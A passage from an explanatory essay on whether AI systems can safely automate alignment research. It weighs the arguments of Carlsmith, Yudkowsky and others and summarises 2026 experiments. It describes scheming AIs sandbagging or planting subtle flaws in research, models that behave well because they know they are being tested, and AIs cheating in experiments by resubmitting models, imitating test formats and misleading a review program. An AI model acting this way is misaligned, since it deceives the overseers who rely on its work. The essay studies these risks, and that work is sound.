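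Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than a narrow science does. But he points out that leading AIs have already learned about psychology, game theory and computer security from the internet, so using them for alignment research adds less danger than it would if their makers had kept them ignorant of those subjects. That is a fair point about the AIs companies build, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who was worried about how well an AI can think about a dangerous subject. An AI that spends years of computing time on how models deceive people will probably get better at thinking about deception.

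### Research that people can check

Whether the plan works depends heavily on the third step, in which people check the research. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it:

- In *number-go-up* research, they look at a score. For example, they can count how often a model lies in a fixed set of tests.
- In *normal science*, they rely on experiments and mathematics. They might test a theory about why the model lies by changing the part of it that seems responsible.
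- In *conceptual research*, they can only think and argue. They might have to decide whether a model that never lies in tests would lie if doing so could win it control of the world.

Whether research is conceptual depends on how people check its ideas, not on how profound they are. Einstein's theory of relativity transformed physics, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because others could test its predictions.

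Progress in AI capabilities comes mostly from the first two kinds of work. Alignment also involves a lot of both, but Carlsmith expects a safe superintelligence to need conceptual work too, such as judging strategies and safety cases that nobody can test in time. People have a poor record of settling such questions. Yudkowsky has said that a whole community spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, even though both are honest humans. He asked how the same people would judge arguments from aliens who might be lying.

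A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that capabilities research always has objective measures of success, such as revenue from AI or the production of chips and electricity. A company whose new model fails can also try again. For alignment, people have only their own fallible judgement, and one failure may be final. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, and that if so, no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference.

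Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first, then using it to find better ways of checking the rest. One promising method is *scalable oversight*, in which AIs help people check the work of other AIs. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and point out each other's mistakes, while a person decides who is right.

Researchers can test such methods on questions that already have answers. They could train an AI on data that excludes recent results in string theory, then ask physicists from other fields to work out those results using the AI. If the physicists kept reaching the right answers, researchers would have some reason to trust the method on questions nobody has answered.

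Researchers can also study how an AI's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If they can mark physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be evidence that an AI trained on level 2 can be trusted on level 3.

At first, Carlsmith only needs these methods to confirm that an AI is as good as a top expert, which is much easier than evaluating superhuman research. He hopes that the resulting AIs can help with what comes later. He admits that untrained online workers probably couldn't judge a new string theory paper, however cleverly the task was divided among them, and that experts might be just as lost when judging superhuman work.

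Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate would solve the problem, and their doubts begin at an earlier step. Breaking a hard question into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge. One part might be whether an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model provides any evidence about Agent 1, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Somebody then has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods can't do this well when the answers are uncertain and depend on one another.

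### Honest mistakes

If the AIs and their human colleagues can see that they have failed to find a way to align Agent 1, they can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that the researchers will wrongly believe they have succeeded, and argue that this could happen even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Training can make an AI's mistakes harder to see. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, of which 90 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong in ways that reviewers never notice. Developers then train it to produce work that reviewers approve of, and it stops making the obvious mistakes. The share of wrong results falls from 10% to about 1%, but reviewers catch none of the mistakes that remain.

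An AI may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that sets up a test for scheming and puts "scheming test" in a file name that the tested model can read. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check the file names. The model would then behave well because it knew about the test, and its good score would be little evidence that it doesn't scheme.

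People can draw a wrong conclusion from correct papers if they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that Agent 1 is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are no evidence either way. Then the chance of scheming is about 5%.

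Human scientists also share mistakes. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments undermined the idea in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity helped to displace it in 1905. The mistake did no serious harm during those 18 years, so physicists had time to correct it. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may have only days to correct their mistake.

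One forum participant suggested asking an AI to write an alignment textbook as good as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could write in 20 years. Experts would check it, and could also reset the AI, ask for several more textbooks, and compare the proofs, since an AI with no memory of the earlier books would struggle to plant the same subtle flaw in all of them. Comparing textbooks is a sensible precaution against some kinds of deception, but it is much weaker against honest mistakes, because copies of one AI have the same training and probably the same blind spots.

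Another participant replied that most of alignment involves working out what to prove about agents that might deceive people, rather than proving difficult theorems, so the AI would have to understand deception. A third argued that a safe design must also resist attack, so its designer must be able to think like an attacker. The first participant answered that some people are brilliant at computer security and terrible at deceiving anyone. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of an AI good enough to write the textbook.

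### Deliberate sabotage

A misaligned AI could plant errors in its research or *sandbag* (deliberately do worse work than it can). If it wanted Agent 1 to share its goals, it might do excellent work on nearly everything but leave one weakness in the method people use to align Agent 1.

A research AI may be far too weak to overpower anyone and still cause a catastrophe if people trust its research and use it to build something stronger. This is a problem with relying on passive safety, since keeping the AI away from weapons and the internet doesn't help if the harm comes through the report its operators asked it to write.

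Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful research despite this risk:

- The first AIs good enough to do the research may not be schemers. He thinks current models very probably aren't, and that future ones may not be if developers build them in similar ways.
- If they are, researchers may be able to detect it and train it away.
- If that fails too, people might still get good research from a schemer by restricting what it can do and checking its work very strictly.

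He calls the last option scary and would use it only until researchers had learned how to prevent scheming. It would also work much better for research that people can test. They can rerun the tests if a scheming AI claims to have halved a model's rate of lying. But if it claims that a new kind of AI will never need watching, they have to judge its argument, and a schemer would have reason to make a bad argument persuasive.

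A mistaken AI and a misaligned one both cause the most trouble when people have no reliable way to check the answer, but a misaligned AI can look for such cases. Testing a random sample of an AI's work is therefore a good way to estimate how often it makes honest mistakes, but not how often it cheats.

### What the 2026 experiments tested

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the most direct test described here of AIs as alignment researchers. They had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, inventing facts, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

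Five AIs worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model, and the AIs shared their results before trying again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The AIs weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

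The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed, using three to five sets of tests for each fault. To stop the AIs from concentrating on one set, they combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only about 32%. A method that made no progress on one set would score zero overall.

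The AIs made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods beat the original model on tests the AIs had never seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Those methods also improved the models in almost every case in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when the AIs practised on only one set of tests, the results didn't carry over, so success depended heavily on which tests people had chosen.

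Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the AIs' best method beat the best human idea. The AIs took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again, while the AIs' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without making the model significantly worse at something else. A fairer comparison would let people revise their ideas too. Still, giving the AIs a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests they didn't need much guidance on this kind of problem.

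They seem to have relied heavily on published work. For example, 98% of their methods for stopping a model from agreeing with false beliefs were versions of one known approach. Reusing a known approach is a good way to fix a known fault, but it gives little reason to expect the new ideas that aligning a superintelligence might require.

Chen and colleagues found that the AIs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. In others, the AI imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. They caught the cheating by reading the AIs' reasoning, and they say these AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate offers little reassurance about AIs that would try hard.

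In a second experiment, a weaker AI trained a slightly stronger one, which is what the plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

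This is the best evidence so far that one round of bootstrapping can work, but it was an easy round. The stronger model scored only 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the weaker model's 156, and it had already received some training related to alignment. For practice, Sonnet 5 also used the same kind of test that Chen and colleagues used for the final score. They didn't examine whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker AI can correct behaviour that people know how to measure, but not whether people could have recognised a fault they had no test for.

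Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that is harder to score. They gave the agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The original researchers graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

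Two papers are too few to establish a general rate of failure, and the original researchers may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. But they were unusually well placed to judge, because they had worked on the same questions. The result fits Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which AI did well when somebody had turned a problem into a score, and much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The second step of the plan requires both kinds of work, so this is evidence that AI in mid-2026 could do only part of that step.

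OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wants it to work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

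According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still decide what needs doing, and several AI agents each do a limited part of the work. OpenAI's figures show how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Like the other two results, the announcement is mainly about the second step, whether AI can do the research. The March 2028 date is a target, and the announcement offers no evidence about whether people can check alignment research they don't understand.

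None of this work tested whether a method can align an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Researchers can't safely give such an AI a real chance to take over and see what it does. Carlsmith replies that people often make sound predictions about situations they haven't tried. Before you hand a friend a kitchen knife, for example, you can be confident that he won't stab you with it. But that confidence comes from long experience of people with knives, and nobody has any experience of an AI that could take over the world.

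### A problem of unknown difficulty

A critic on another forum objected that bootstrapping applies methods nobody has tried before to a problem of unknown difficulty, and that everyone dies if it fails. Researchers tried a version of the method in 2026, which weakens the objection that it is untried. Their experiments do less to address the problem's unknown difficulty, because Chen and colleagues studied faults that researchers already knew how to detect. Alignment would be easy if those were the only kind.

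The critic thought that even an easy problem could be fatal if people had to get it right on the first try. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and inventors improved on it for decades. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 and is said to have crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes, which nobody working on pumps had ever needed. Similarly, each AI in the series might help fix every fault its predecessors had shown, and the last one might still have a fault that only a superintelligence can have.

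A supporter of bootstrapping can answer that small steps would reveal such faults while they were still minor, and that developers can learn as much from minor failures as from serious ones. This depends on faults growing gradually and appearing in weaker systems. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to win, the earlier steps would not reveal the problem.

The plan may also take too long. With six rounds of six months each, the developer would need three years, longer than the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expected the leaders to have. Carlsmith agrees that doing all this in the middle of a race would be extremely dangerous, and that developers would still have to hold back their most capable systems during the research. He favours the plan partly because he doubts that governments will agree to a very long halt, but the plan still seems to need a short one.

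The plan could help people even if it never produces an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could find evidence of how dangerous AI is, which might persuade governments to stop. He also thinks AI's work would usually be easier to check in areas such as forecasting, computer security and chips that monitor computing than in conceptual alignment research. This is close to Yudkowsky's first reply to Ngo, that anyone able to use AI safely should look for an easier job than solving alignment. Monitoring chips that AI helped engineers build could help governments enforce a halt long enough for people to check the harder research properly, even though the chips wouldn't make superintelligence safe.
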